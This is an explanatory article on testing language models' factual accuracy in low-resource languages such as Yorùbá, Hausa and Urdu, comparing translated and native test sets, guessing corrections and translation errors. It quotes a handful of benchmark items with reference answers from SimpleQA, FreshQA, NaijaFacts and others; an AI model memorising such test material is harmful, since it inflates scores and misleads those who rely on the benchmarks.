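# Measuring the factual accuracy of language models in low-resource languages: translated and native test sets

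## What factuality tests measure and which languages count as low-resource

A factuality test is a set of questions or claims that researchers give a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to measure how often its statements about the world are true. Each question or claim, called an item, has a reference answer that the test's makers consider correct. The score is usually the share of items on which the model's reply agrees with the reference answer.

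Thoresen and Smart (2026) point out in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* that the best-known factuality tests are mostly in English. Testing in Yorùbá or Icelandic requires translating English items or writing new ones. Either way, the scores are harder to interpret than English ones because there are more possible sources of error.

### True statements and faithful ones

Factuality is whether a model's statements about the world are true, while faithfulness is whether its statements match a text it was given. Thoresen and Smart illustrate the difference with two errors. A model that says the Eiffel Tower is in London has made a factual error, whatever text it was given. A model that summarises a passage about climate change and adds a claim missing from the passage has been unfaithful, even if the claim is true.

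An answer can be true but unfaithful to its source document. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. A user asks where the Games were held according to the document, and the model replies "Paris" instead of "Mars", which would have been faithful but false.

Many papers call both kinds of error "hallucination", but their definitions conflict. Thoresen and Smart count factual errors as one kind of hallucination. Bang and colleagues use the word only for output that conflicts with the model's training data or its input. Suppose someone now asks a model whose training data ends in September 2023 for the latest Summer Olympics, and it answers Tokyo, 2021. Bang and colleagues would not call this a hallucination, since the answer agrees with the training data, but it is false and a factuality test has to mark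 it wrong. Factuality tests therefore need a standard of truth outside the model, which Bang and colleagues admit can be hard to define and is sometimes controversial.

The distinction matters when reading published results for small languages. Thoresen and Smart's own benchmark measures faithfulness. They gave five models Wikipedia passages with questions in English, German, Danish and Icelandic, and trained a classifier to flag the parts of each answer that the passage did not support. With the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the classifier flagged something in 60% of the Icelandic answers and 7% of the English ones, though they warn that the classifier may raise more false alarms in lower-resource languages. These results show a large gap in how well the model sticks to a text, but they are not evidence that it has fewer facts available in Icelandic.

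Factuality tests usually give the model nothing to read, so they measure what it has stored in its parameters during training. If the model can search the web, its score also depends on whether a good page exists, whether the search finds it, and whether the model reports it faithfully. Scores with and without search therefore measure different things, even on the same questions. Bang and colleagues expect retrieved text to improve factuality, and for the Olympics question it plainly would. Among English tests, SimpleQA is better suited to testing memory because its short questions have stable answers, while FreshQA is better suited to testing with search because the answers to its questions can change. For a language with few web pages, a search in that language may return little of use, though an English page may still hold the answer.

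### One fact written three ways

Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, built a test from Nigerian official statistics. One of its items concerns the 2024 Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey, a national household survey whose interviewers questioned women aged 15 to 49. Afolabi and colleagues use a short open question, and the same fact is easy to recast in the other two common formats:

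- Short open question: What was the age range of the women interviewed for the 2024 survey? (Reference answer: 15 to 49 years.)
- Multiple choice: the same question, followed by four options: 12 to 45, 15 to 49, 18 to 49, 18 to 60.
- True/false claim: "The women interviewed for the 2024 survey were aged 15 to 49" (true), or the same sentence with "18 to 60" (false).

Guessing raises scores much more in some formats than in others. If a model can correctly answer a share *p* of the items in a test and guesses blindly on the rest, with *k* possible replies to each item, its expected accuracy is *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*. For open questions, *k* is so large that the second term is close to zero. Guessing adds up to 25 percentage points with four options and up to 50 with true/false claims.

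| Share of facts the model has | Open question | Four options | True/false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 0% | 25% | 50% |
| 20% | about 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 50% | about 50% | 62.5% | 75% |

The same model, with the same knowledge, can thus score 20% on one test and 60% on another. Guessing also shrinks the differences between models' scores. The bottom two rows are 30 points apart on open questions but only 15 apart on true/false claims, so a true/false test needs more items to tell two models apart. Subtracting 1/*k* from the observed accuracy and dividing the result by 1 − 1/*k* gives *p*, which corrects for guessing.

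Models rarely guess completely at random. A model may rule out two implausible options and choose randomly between the others. It may also guess by analogy. Surveys of this family use the age range 15 to 49 for women in most countries, so a model that has retained nothing from the Nigerian report could still get this item right, even in the open format. When the test uses claims, a model that labels every claim true scores 70% on a set in which 70% of the claims are true. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on true claims and the accuracy on false claims, gives that model 50%.

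Open questions are harder to grade because a correct answer can be worded in different ways, such as "15–49" or "from fifteen to forty-nine". Afolabi and colleagues used an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answer against the reference answer. Their judge marks abstentions, where the model declines to answer, as wrong, so guessing can't lower a model's score. Multiple-choice questions and claims need no judge if the model replies with only a letter or a single word. They also require less skill in the language, since the model has to read Yorùbá but hardly has to write it.

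### What "low-resource" means

A low-resource language is one with little digital text to train and test models on, regardless of how many people speak it. The number of Wikipedia articles in a language is a common rough measure of how much digital text it has.

| Language | Speakers | Wikipedia articles, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| English | over 1 billion | 7,274,000 |
| Swedish | 13 million | 2,632,000 |
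| Hausa | 94 million | 122,000 |
| Igbo | 34 million (native speakers only) | 57,000 (August 2025) |
| Yorùbá | 50 million | 41,000 |

The Igbo article count comes from greenman.co.za's *African Language Wikipedias* (2025), a blogger's regular tally of the African editions.

Swedish has the fewest speakers of any language in this table but the second-most articles. Hausa has about seven times as many speakers as Swedish and less than a twentieth as many articles. Icelandic, with fewer than half a million speakers, has 61,000 articles, more than Yorùbá has.

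Figures for the web as a whole are just as lopsided. According to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), English accounted for 49.5% of websites in August 2026, Spanish for 6.0% and German for 5.9%. That leaves less than 39% for all other languages. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) also puts English at nearly half of all web addresses, and reports that languages of poorer countries are underrepresented online even where they have hundreds of millions of speakers.

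The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much text it has online, which depends on who has internet access, who has had schooling in the language, and which language they choose when writing for strangers. Nigeria's official language is English, reports like the 2024 survey appear in English, and much of what Yorùbá speakers publish is in English too.

Article counts also mislead, though less badly. Pew Research Center's *English is the most common language on Wikipedia* shows that the Swedish edition grew from 0.3 million articles in 2010 to 1.9 million in 2015, and attributes part of its content to bots, programs that generate articles automatically. The extreme case is Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, which has the second-largest Wikipedia. Bots started nearly all of its 6.1 million articles, and it has about 245 active users. The Hausa edition has almost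 doubled since August 2025, when it had 65,572 articles according to the blog greenman.co.za. But the blog also warns that many Hausa and Igbo articles are short stubs without sources, or copies from another language with English names left in, so the amount of useful text may not have grown as much.

An article count can also understate the resources a model has for a language. Nigerian Pidgin has only about 1,600 articles, yet models lose less accuracy in it than in Yorùbá, Igbo or Hausa, which Afolabi and colleagues attribute to its closeness to English. The relevant quantity is how much text the model can use, including text in related languages, but nobody has a clean measure of that.

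Researchers have not agreed on a threshold below which a language counts as low-resource. Swedish, Estonian (263,000 articles) and Korean (776,000) are better called medium-resource, and much of the most careful work on building factuality tests has been done in these languages. The results are a reasonable starting point for Hausa or Yorùbá but may well be too optimistic, since translation systems, LLM judges and the models under test all have less Hausa and Yorùbá text to learn from.

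### Translated and native test sets

A translated test set consists of questions or claims written in one language, usually English, and then translated into the language tested. Uhura, for example, contains English science and truthfulness questions translated into six African languages. A native test set consists of items originally written in the language tested, usually from local sources.

Translating an existing test is cheaper than writing a new one in each language, and scores are easy to compare because the items are the same. But translated tests include little local knowledge, meaning facts that are well known where people speak the language and hardly known elsewhere. Afolabi and colleagues criticize most existing tests for African languages for translating generic questions, which can show whether a model can process Hausa but not whether it has any information about the places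 where people speak it. They acknowledge exceptions such as Afri-MCQA, for which native speakers of 15 African languages wrote 7,500 questions and answers about their own cultures.

Writing questions natively and asking about local matters are separate decisions, though, as NaijaFacts shows. Native speakers and statistics experts at Obafemi Awolowo University wrote its 100 questions in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, then translated them into English, the reverse of the usual direction. The team later replaced Nigeria with the United Kingdom and the United States, which produced Yorùbá questions about British statistics. One could also translate an English question about Lagos into Yorùbá.

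Official statistics don't fit the idea of local knowledge well. Nigeria's fertility rate is a fact about Nigeria, but few people in Lagos could recite it. A model may get such figures wrong and still be accurate on the subjects its users talk about.

### Four causes of a low score

All eight models that Afolabi and colleagues tested got the survey's age range right in English, and only four did in Yorùbá. A wrong reply to the Yorùbá version could have come about in several ways:

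- Bad translation. The Yorùbá and English wordings may not ask quite the same thing.
- Weak command of the language. The wording is fine, and the model misreads it or cannot put its answer into Yorùbá.
- A missing fact. The model never picked up the age range in any language.
- Faulty grading. The reply is right and the judge rejects it. The reference answer in Yorùbá is "Odun 15 si 49", and a judge with poor Yorùbá might not recognise another way of putting it.

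The English results for this item make it unlikely that the models lack the fact, though some may have guessed the answer by analogy. These results are not enough to distinguish between the other three causes.

Researchers distinguish a language effect, the accuracy lost when the same fact is asked in another language, from a knowledge effect, the accuracy lost because the model lacks the fact in every language. For Yorùbá, the obvious estimate of the language effect is English accuracy minus Yorùbá accuracy. But that difference also includes any translation and grading errors in the Yorùbá version, which make the model's Yorùbá look worse than it is. Failure in every language suggests that the model lacks the fact, but a wrong reference answer produces the same pattern. Bang and colleagues found incorrect reference answers in TruthfulQA, a widely used English test of common misconceptions.

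The remedy for a low score depends on its cause. A developer whose model is weak in Hausa can train it on more Hausa text. If the model lacks the facts, that may not help, and Afolabi and colleagues argue from their own scores for adding African data to training sets and letting models look up figures in official tables. Bad translation and faulty grading require changes to the test rather than the model.

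Public bodies also have a stake in factuality tests. Nigeria's communications ministry helped to build N-ATLaS, one of the models in the NaijaFacts comparison. The World Bank calls for deliberate investment in text for underrepresented languages and in local AI development, because so little text in those languages is online. A funder would need a factuality test to learn whether such spending makes models' answers more accurate. Users increasingly treat language models as a source of facts, but they seldom see the test scores and depend on whoever chose the model behind the service they use.

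## Choosing which English questions to reuse

The quickest way to get a factuality test in Urdu or Hausa is to translate an English one. SimpleQA and FreshQA are good candidates because they are free to download and people checked their reference answers. One team has already fully translated both into Urdu. But both tests were designed for English, and several design choices have unintended effects when the questions are translated.

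### SimpleQA

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions from OpenAI. Human annotators wrote each question along with a reference answer and a link to a web page that supports it. Every question needed a single indisputable answer, so an annotator had to ask in which city Barack and Michelle Obama met rather than where they met. The answer also had to stay the same over time, so a question about a character's partner in a running TV series had to name the season. Wei and colleagues did not let annotators meet this requirement by adding "as of 2023".

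A second annotator then answered each question without seeing the first annotator's answer. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if the two answers matched, the second annotator judged the answer unique and timeless, and the supporting links came from at least two websites. As a final check, a third annotator answered 1,000 of the remaining questions, and an automatic grader marked 56 of those answers wrong. Wei and colleagues read all 56 and found that 15 were correct and 13 were the third annotator's mistakes. The other 28 were due to faults in the questions, such as reputable sources that disagree about a date. They estimated the error rate of the whole set at about 3%. A translated version inherits those errors, in addition to any that translation introduces.

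SimpleQA is hard by design. While writing each question, annotators saw four answers from OpenAI models and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. All four answers came from versions of GPT-4 until near the end, when one came from the weaker GPT-3.5, which let in some easier questions. The best model that Wei and colleagues tested in 2024, o1-preview, answered 42.7% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 38.2%. The questions were also hard for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not used in the selection and answered 28.9% correctly.

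### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found a good deal to fix and cut the set to 1,000 questions.

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Allowing only one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Dropping near-duplicates | 2,664 |
| Dropping questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 |
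| Balancing answer types and topics | 1,218 |
| Dropping questions whose sources conflict | 1,073 |
| Dropping questions that all the leading models answered correctly | 1,000 |

The most striking redundancy was a group of 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. Anyone who translates the original set has to translate nearly the same sentence 119 times, and a bad choice of word for "municipality" would spoil them all.

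Haas and colleagues also corrected some reference answers and gave many numerical answers an acceptable range. For a question about how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, they replaced the original answer, 8,282, with a range of 8,199 to 8,365. They dropped 809 otherwise sound questions because of publishers' restrictions.

Cleaning made the test easier, because models can't reliably answer a question whose reference answer is wrong. The last step made it harder again, and average scores ended up almost where they had been. Gemini 2.5 Pro led in September 2025 with 55.6 on a measure that combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on those the model attempts. In December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) reported plain accuracy of 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, against 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stronger models have come out since, so the best English scores of late 2026 are probably higher. In all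 these figures, the models answered without search. Haas and colleagues found that scores are close to perfect with search switched on.

### FreshQA and answers that expire

SimpleQA's makers avoided facts that change, while Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, went looking for them. They wanted to know whether models keep up with the world, and recruited researchers and freelancers to write FreshQA, a set of 600 questions in four equal groups:

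- Never-changing: the breed of dog that Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping (Pembroke Welsh corgis).
- Slow-changing, where the answer lasts for several years: the number of vehicle models that Tesla offers (five at the time).
- Fast-changing, where the answer lasts a year or less: Brad Pitt's most recent film.
- False-premise: the round in which Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open. He did not play that year, because his vaccination status kept him out of the tournament, and a model has to point this out to get credit.

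Vu and colleagues left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week, and gave each remaining question a date for its next review. Questions can also move between groups. For example, "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise when they wrote it, but would become a fast-changing question if Musk remarried.

The project promised regular updates. The FreshLLMs page on the code-sharing site GitHub lists new versions roughly every week through most of 2024, and a copy of that page at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists a version from 6 May 2025. A translation would contain the answers as of a single date. In a Hausa FreshQA, half the reference answers would immediately start to go out of date, and someone would have to translate each correction made to the English version. Otherwise, graders would mark up-to-date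 answers wrong. This would lower the scores of newer models most, since they are the most likely to have the current fact, and on an old enough translation they might score below the models they replaced.

Older English sets have the same problem to a lesser degree. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* that answers can change for 18% of the questions in Natural Questions and 6% of those in TriviaQA, two widely used sets. The average over six such sets was about 10%. One set's answer key lists Nigeria as Africa's largest economy, but by 2025 South Africa's was the largest.

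Pletenev and colleagues also made EverGreenQA, a set of 4,757 questions, most of them from users of a Russian AI assistant, each labelled by whether its answer changes. It covers Russian, English, French, German, Hebrew, Arabic and Chinese. They trained a small classifier, EG-E5, on this set and validated it on FreshQA, which they translated into all seven languages, merging its slow- and fast-changing groups into one. This is a good way to reuse FreshQA because the classifier predicts only whether an answer can change, and that label usually stays correct even after the answer has changed. Pletenev and colleagues note that none of the seven languages is low-resource.

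### What happens to the design after translation

SimpleQA's difficulty is based on English answers, which causes two problems. The simpler one is that many questions are wasted, because a question can reveal a language effect only if the model answers it correctly in English. GPT-4o-mini got 8.6% of SimpleQA right, or about 370 questions. The other 3,950 or so can't help measure what it loses in Urdu, however good the translation. Most of the questions are useful for a model that scores 72% in English, but teams working on low-resource languages may well care about small models, which are cheap to run.

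The other problem is bias. Some questions may have been included because GPT-4 misread the English wording, not because the fact was obscure. If the Urdu translation is clearer, the model regains those points and the language effect looks smaller than it is. Nobody seems to have measured this directly, but selecting questions that models get wrong does affect scores. Haas and colleagues preferred questions that GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash all got wrong. GPT-4o then scored 3.5 points lower on their version than on the original, and Claude Sonnet 4, a close relative of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 4.4 points lower. GPT-5 and o3 scored slightly higher on the new version. It seems safer to compare languages using models that weren't used to choose the questions.

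SimpleQA's topics reflect the interests of people who look things up in English. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of its questions, followed by fandom.com, which hosts fan-written encyclopedias, with 410. One question is about when the American record industry certified a Carrie Underwood album as gold, and another is about which US station first showed a Canadian reality series. There are also questions about Colombia, India and Malawi, but a Malawian would be unlikely to ask them. One is about the longitude of Lilongwe in decimal format. Haas and colleagues balanced the topics, but this doesn't ensure a balance of places. In the current version, politics accounts for 18% of questions and sports for 12%, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, which doesn't break these topics down by country.

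*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a newer English set, FACTS Parametric, that starts from questions many users have shown interest in. Its makers accept only facts that are fixed or tied to a date and that Wikipedia supports. This selection should remove much of the trivia, but it may not bring the set closer to what Hausa speakers ask, since they are presumably a small share of the users.

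False-premise questions pose a different problem, because a model needs to know a particular news story to reject many of the premises in FreshQA. Besides the Djokovic question, there is one about Donald Trump's first tweet after Elon Musk let him back on Twitter in 2022, though he did not tweet that year. Under lenient marking, Vu and colleagues gave GPT-4, whose training data ended in 2021, credit on 66.9% of all false-premise questions but 83.9% of those about matters before 2022. If a model fails the Djokovic question in Yorùbá, the story may have had little coverage in Yorùbá, the model may have misread the question, or it may accept whatever premise it is given. False premises that contradict general knowledge are better suited to reuse. NVIDIA's *FreshQA Evaluator* documentation has two good examples: when the first human landed on Mars, and which antibiotics work best against the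 flu, which is a virus.

### The Urdu sets

Urdu has about 232 million speakers but accounts for less than 0.5% of online content, according to *UrduFactCheck* (Ahmad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2025). Ahmad and colleagues built two Urdu test sets from English ones. One of them, UrduFactQA, consists of all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and all 600 FreshQA questions, including the questions about the 119 Colombian municipalities and the Trump tweet. They give no date for the version of FreshQA they used.

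UrduFactBench is a set of 1,006 true/false claims for testing automatic fact-checkers. The claims come from three English sets:

| Source | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Factcheck-Bench | 472 | 159 |
| FacTool-QA | 177 | 56 |
| BingCheck | 100 | 42 |

Two of the sources had four labels, which Ahmad and colleagues reduced to two, counting partially supported claims as true. BingCheck had 3,581 true claims and 42 false ones, so they kept a sample of 100 true ones. Even so, three-quarters of the claims in UrduFactBench are true, and label balance matters a good deal for claims.

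The researchers first tested three models by having each translate 50 claims and 50 question-answer pairs into Urdu. Annotators preferred GPT-4o's translations. They then wrote 100 example translations, 20 for each of the five English sources, and the software gave GPT-4o the most relevant examples with each new item. One native speaker reviewed every draft, and a second checked it independently. All the annotators had at least finished secondary school and had parents from Urdu-speaking regions.

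Ahmad and colleagues then tested twelve models on UrduFactQA. They graded replies with a pipeline of language models rather than against the reference answers. The pipeline split each reply into separate claims, translated search queries into English, searched Google, translated the results back into Urdu and had GPT-4o-mini judge each claim. The two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o4-mini, did best, with up to 46% of their claims judged true. Open models, including ALIF, which was made for Urdu, often scored below 25%. These models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how models of late 2026 would perform.

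The 46% is not comparable with English SimpleQA scores, because it measures the share of claims judged true, not the share of questions answered correctly. A reply to "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" could contain a true claim about the award and still name the wrong person. The pipeline also marks many true claims as false. When Ahmad and colleagues tested the same set-up on UrduFactBench, it correctly labelled 58% of the true claims from FacTool-QA and 78% of the false ones. If *t* is the real share of true claims in a model's replies, a pipeline with those error rates would report 0.58*t* + 0.22(1 − *t*). Setting this equal to 0.46 gives a *t* of about 0.67. With the rates for BingCheck (55% and 88%), *t* is about 0.79. These corrections are rough, since the pipeline's error rates may differ on model replies, but they suggest that the best models' Urdu answers were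 much more accurate than the published figure, and that the ranking of the models is more reliable than the percentages.

Ahmad and colleagues searched in English partly because there is little reliable Urdu text online. Of the 60 errors they examined from each version of their pipeline, missing or poor evidence caused 29 when the pipeline searched only in Urdu and 20 when it searched in English. Live search also kept FreshQA's expired answers from distorting the results, because the pipeline never used them. Those answers would be a problem for a team that graded UrduFactQA against its stored answers.

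### Reasons to reuse English questions

There is still a decent case for reusing English questions, partly because it saves time. SimpleQA comes with sources and with answers that two people reached independently. Producing these is the slow part of writing a test, so the Urdu team could concentrate on the language.

Reusing English questions also tests the same facts in every language, which is necessary for estimating how the language itself affects accuracy. Native questions allow this comparison only if someone translates them into English. The comparison doesn't show whether a translated test ranks models in the same order as a native one.

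The third attraction is that English scores for most major models are already public, though they depend on how the tester asks the questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs SimpleQA Verified itself. When it gave models only the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 it began telling models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for a wrong answer. Abstentions fell from an average of 15% to under 1%, and Epoch AI retired its earlier scores. An Urdu score obtained without such an instruction isn't comparable with an English score obtained with it.

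A published average is also no use to a team that translates only some of the questions. Epoch AI shows models' answers question by question, so the team can calculate the English score for its own selection, or it can run the English questions again. Public questions can also leak into training data, which Epoch AI suspects happened with one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct. If a model has memorised the English questions and answers, its English score will be too high, and part of the drop in Urdu will be due to memorisation rather than the change of language.

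### A selection procedure

It makes sense to select questions before paying for any translation. Four checks cover the problems above.

1. Stable answer. Could the answer be different in five years? EG-E5 can do a first pass, and its lack of low-resource languages doesn't matter here because the questions are still in English. It makes mistakes with superlatives and with facts about living people, so a person should look at those.
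2. Answerable in the target language. Can a native speaker put the question naturally and give a short answer that others would recognise as the same one? For false premises, would a well-informed speaker know that the premise is false?
3. Local relevance. Would people who speak the language plausibly ask this, or at least care about the answer? Several speakers should judge, as one person's interests are a poor guide.
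4. No dependence on English wording. Titles, abbreviations, spelling, puns and quotations are the usual culprits.

Here is how five questions from the English sets fare if the target language is Hausa.

| Question | Stable | Answerable | Relevant | Free of English wording | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was US president in 1995? | yes | yes | fairly | yes | keep |
| Which antibiotics are most effective against the flu? | yes | probably | yes | yes | keep after checking the word for "flu" |
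| What is the largest economy in Africa? | no | yes | yes | yes | rewrite |
| In which round did Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open? | yes | doubtful | hardly | yes | drop |
| In which South Park episode does Aunt Jemima first appear? (Number and title) | yes | partly | no | no | drop |

The first question, an example from *The FACTS Leaderboard*, is so easy that nearly every model will get it right in English, which makes a wrong answer in Hausa informative. The antibiotics question is the most useful of the five to users, but it works only if the Hausa word for flu doesn't also cover bacterial infections, and only a native speaker can determine whether it does.

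The question about Africa's largest economy matters to Nigerians, but its answer has already gone out of date once. Specifying a year and a measure, such as output in US dollars in 2018, solves this, but the rewritten question needs a new reference answer and no longer has a published English score. The South Park question is unsuitable because the expected title, "Gluten Free Ebola", is an English phrase. A model might reasonably translate it into Hausa, and a grader might then reject it. Asking only for the number would avoid this, but the question matters to few Hausa speakers, so it can be left out.

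How relevant the questions must be to local users depends on the purpose of the test. To measure only the language effect, a team can keep many questions that nobody in Kano would ask, as long as models answer them correctly in English. But if the team wants to know how often an assistant misleads its Hausa users, it can't keep many of these questions and will have to write some of its own. Neither purpose gives the team much reason to select again for difficulty in English.

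Most candidate questions will be rejected. Haas and colleagues kept 23% of SimpleQA without considering relevance to any particular place. At that rate, a team would need about 2,200 English questions to get 500 usable ones. This is only a rough guide, because Haas and colleagues also had reasons for cutting questions that a Hausa team may not share.

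## Translating the questions and checking the result

Translation errors can make a good English question invalid. Some are obvious to a native speaker, but others change the question's meaning while leaving the wording natural.

### Errors that translation introduces

Translation systems sometimes change the names of real people, which translators normally leave alone. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) found an Icelandic science question that says Louis Guðmundsson invented a process that reduced the bacteria in milk, where the English original has Louis Pasteur. Changing the surname removes a useful clue, since pasteurisation is named after Pasteur.

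Names are also a problem when the language uses a non-Latin script. Urdu writers usually leave out short vowels, so an unfamiliar foreign name can be read in several ways, and a model may mistake it for someone else's. Adding the Latin spelling in brackets prevents this but gives the model part of the English question.

Units and dates can change in translation without anyone noticing. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) describes a Slovene version of a school maths problem in which feet became metres, which invalidated the calculation. Dates need particular care in Amharic because Ethiopia's calendar runs seven or eight years behind the Gregorian one. The year 2010 in an Amharic question could therefore mean 2017 or 2018.

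Some questions contain clues that work only in English. Etori, Kanepajs and colleagues (2025) translated one in *LAG-MMLU* that asks what type of ocean Columbus sailed in 1492 according to the nursery rhyme, with the options calm, blue, windy and really big. Many English speakers know the line about the ocean blue, and those who don't may notice that "blue" rhymes with "two", but the rhyme is lost in Latvian.

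Translation can also add clues. The Latvian adjectives in this question need a particular case ending, which the translation system got wrong in all four options. A human editor corrected all four; correcting only "blue", the right answer, would have given it away.

A translated question can also gain a second right answer. The human hand has 27 bones, but the Swahili word *mkono* can mean either the hand or the whole arm, which has 30 bones including the hand. Translation left another question with no right answer in the Icelandic version of Belebele, a reading test that exists in over a hundred languages. The options are all countries and other political entities, and the right one is Turkey, but the Icelandic text has *kalkúnn*, which means the bird.

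Other questions become impossible to answer. In one Icelandic item, "protist", a kind of simple organism, was mistranslated as "antibody", so the question is which antibody is a "bi-flagellate autotroph", with the technical term left in English. Another item consists of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. Even a flawless translation may make no sense to its readers. Bayes, Azime and colleagues (2024), in *Uhura*, mention a TruthfulQA question about what the word "chav" originally stood for. It is based on the misconception that this British slang word is an acronym, which is not a widespread belief among Zulu speakers.

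Finally, a question can keep its meaning and still read like a translation. Linguists call such wording translationese. In the Latvian machine translation, for example, "children's nursery rhyme" became something like "children's kindergarten rhyme". The wording may not change the answer, but few users would phrase a question that way.

Translators also find mistakes in the English. One science question says "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets", and the German version repeats the mistake. If a translator corrects only the German, the German question becomes better than the English one and the two scores are no longer comparable, so it is better to correct both. *VeritasQA* (Aula-Blasco, Falcão and colleagues, 2025) adapted part of TruthfulQA and corrected wrong answers in all four of its languages. TruthfulQA had, for example, accepted the false statement that Northern Ireland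 is part of Great Britain.

### What broken items cost

Suppose a model can correctly answer 40% of the short open questions in a test, and translation breaks 10% of the questions, regardless of difficulty. The model answers 40% of the intact questions correctly and none of the broken ones, so its score is 0.9 × 40% = 36%. The 4-point drop comes from the translation, but it makes the model seem weaker in that language.

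More generally, let *a* be the model's accuracy on intact items, *g* its accuracy on broken ones and *b* the share of items that are broken. The score is (1 − *b*)*a* + *bg*, and the loss is *b*(*a* − *g*). In the table, 10% of the items are broken and the model guesses blindly on them.

| Test | Intact items | Broken items | Score | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions, model has 40% of the facts | 40% | 0% | 36% | 4 |
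| Four options, model has 40% of the facts | 55% | 25% | 52% | 3 |
| True/false claims, model has 40% of the facts | 70% | 50% | 68% | 2 |
| Open questions, model has 90% of the facts | 90% | 0% | 81% | 9 |

The last row matters more as models improve. A model that is equally good in English and Hausa would seem to lose 9 points in Hausa, and a better model would seem to lose more. Models can also score worse than blind guessing on broken multiple-choice items, because if a mistranslation makes one of the wrong options right, a good model will choose that option and get no credit.

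Most translation errors are less destructive. Thellmann and colleagues studied questions that the translation service DeepL had translated from English into 20 European languages. The questions came from MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), ARC (American school science) and GSM8K (school maths). Language models marked the translation errors, and eight other models answered the questions in English and in translation. The researchers estimated how much a translation error lowered the chance of a correct answer, after allowing for whether the model got the English version right and for faults in the English question.

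GPT-5.2 marked at least one error in the questions behind 63% of the translated answers that Thellmann and colleagues analysed. An error was associated with a drop of about 6.8 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer, so the overall loss was 0.63 × 6.8, or about 4.3 points. That is close to the loss in the first row of the table, but it comes from many small errors instead of a few serious ones. The estimated effect of an error ranged from 5.6 to 7.5 points depending on which language model marked the errors, and was larger for questions that the model could answer in English. Thellmann and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are correlations. Questions with complicated wording may be both harder to translate and harder to answer in a second language, which would exaggerate the effect.

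### How errors can raise a score

Translation can also make a test easier. If a Hausa question is a word-for-word translation that keeps the English word order, a model that learned the fact from English text may match the question to that text more easily. A few leftover English words, like those in the question about the bi-flagellate autotroph, would make the match easier still.

The clearest evidence comes from research on translation systems. Zhang (2019), in *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets*, examined tests covering 17 translation directions and found that systems' scores were inflated when the sentences they had to translate were themselves translations. This does not establish whether translationese also inflates factuality scores. Thellmann and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Choenni, Rajaee and others, which found that machine-translated tests may overestimate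 what models can do, especially in low-resource languages.

Translation can also stop a question from eliciting the misconception it was designed to test. TruthfulQA includes a question about the benefits of eating an apple a day, which is meant to prompt the model to repeat the proverb about keeping the doctor away. In a language without that proverb, a literal translation may be just a question about fruit, and the model is more likely to answer sensibly. Its score then rises even though the model is no more truthful.

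Since errors can push scores in both directions, two translations can produce the same average and still differ on many items.

### Professional and machine translation compared

For *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues had professionals translate TruthfulQA's 817 questions into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish. All four are better described here as medium- or high-resource languages, though the researchers call Basque, Catalan and Galician low-resource. They kept the mostly American subject matter so that the questions would be the same in every language. Translators were to translate proverbs literally, keep English acronyms and explain them, and use the local version of a fictional name if there was one.

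The researchers tested twelve open models from the Llama and Gemma families. Six were base models, which have only learned to continue text, and six had further training to follow instructions. An LLM graded the replies. They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet make a second translation of the whole test, and ran the six instruction-trained models on it.

| Average share of truthful replies | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
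|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-trained models, professional translation | 76.5% | 72.2% | 69.1% | 67.1% | 55.1% |
| Instruction-trained models, machine translation | – | 71.3% | 69.3% | 67.3% | 56.1% |
| Base models, professional translation | 46.3% | 51.7% | 50.0% | 54.1% | 42.1% |

Calvo Figueras and colleagues conclude that the differences between languages are smaller than they expected. That seems fair for Spanish, but a 21-point gap between English and Basque is large for the kind of model people actually use. The base models make the other gaps look smaller than they are, because they often replied that they had no comment in Spanish, Catalan and Galician, and TruthfulQA counts such abstentions as truthful.

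The two translations gave nearly the same averages, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But in each comparison the verdict changed for about 100 of the 817 replies, often just because of a synonym in the question. If 100 verdicts flip at random, the net change has a standard deviation of 10 questions, or 1.2 percentage points, so chance alone could easily produce the small differences in the table. Machine translation was good enough for measuring averages in these languages, but a single question that a model gets right in English and wrong in Basque is very weak evidence about its Basque. The researchers warn that equally good machine translation may not exist for other languages.

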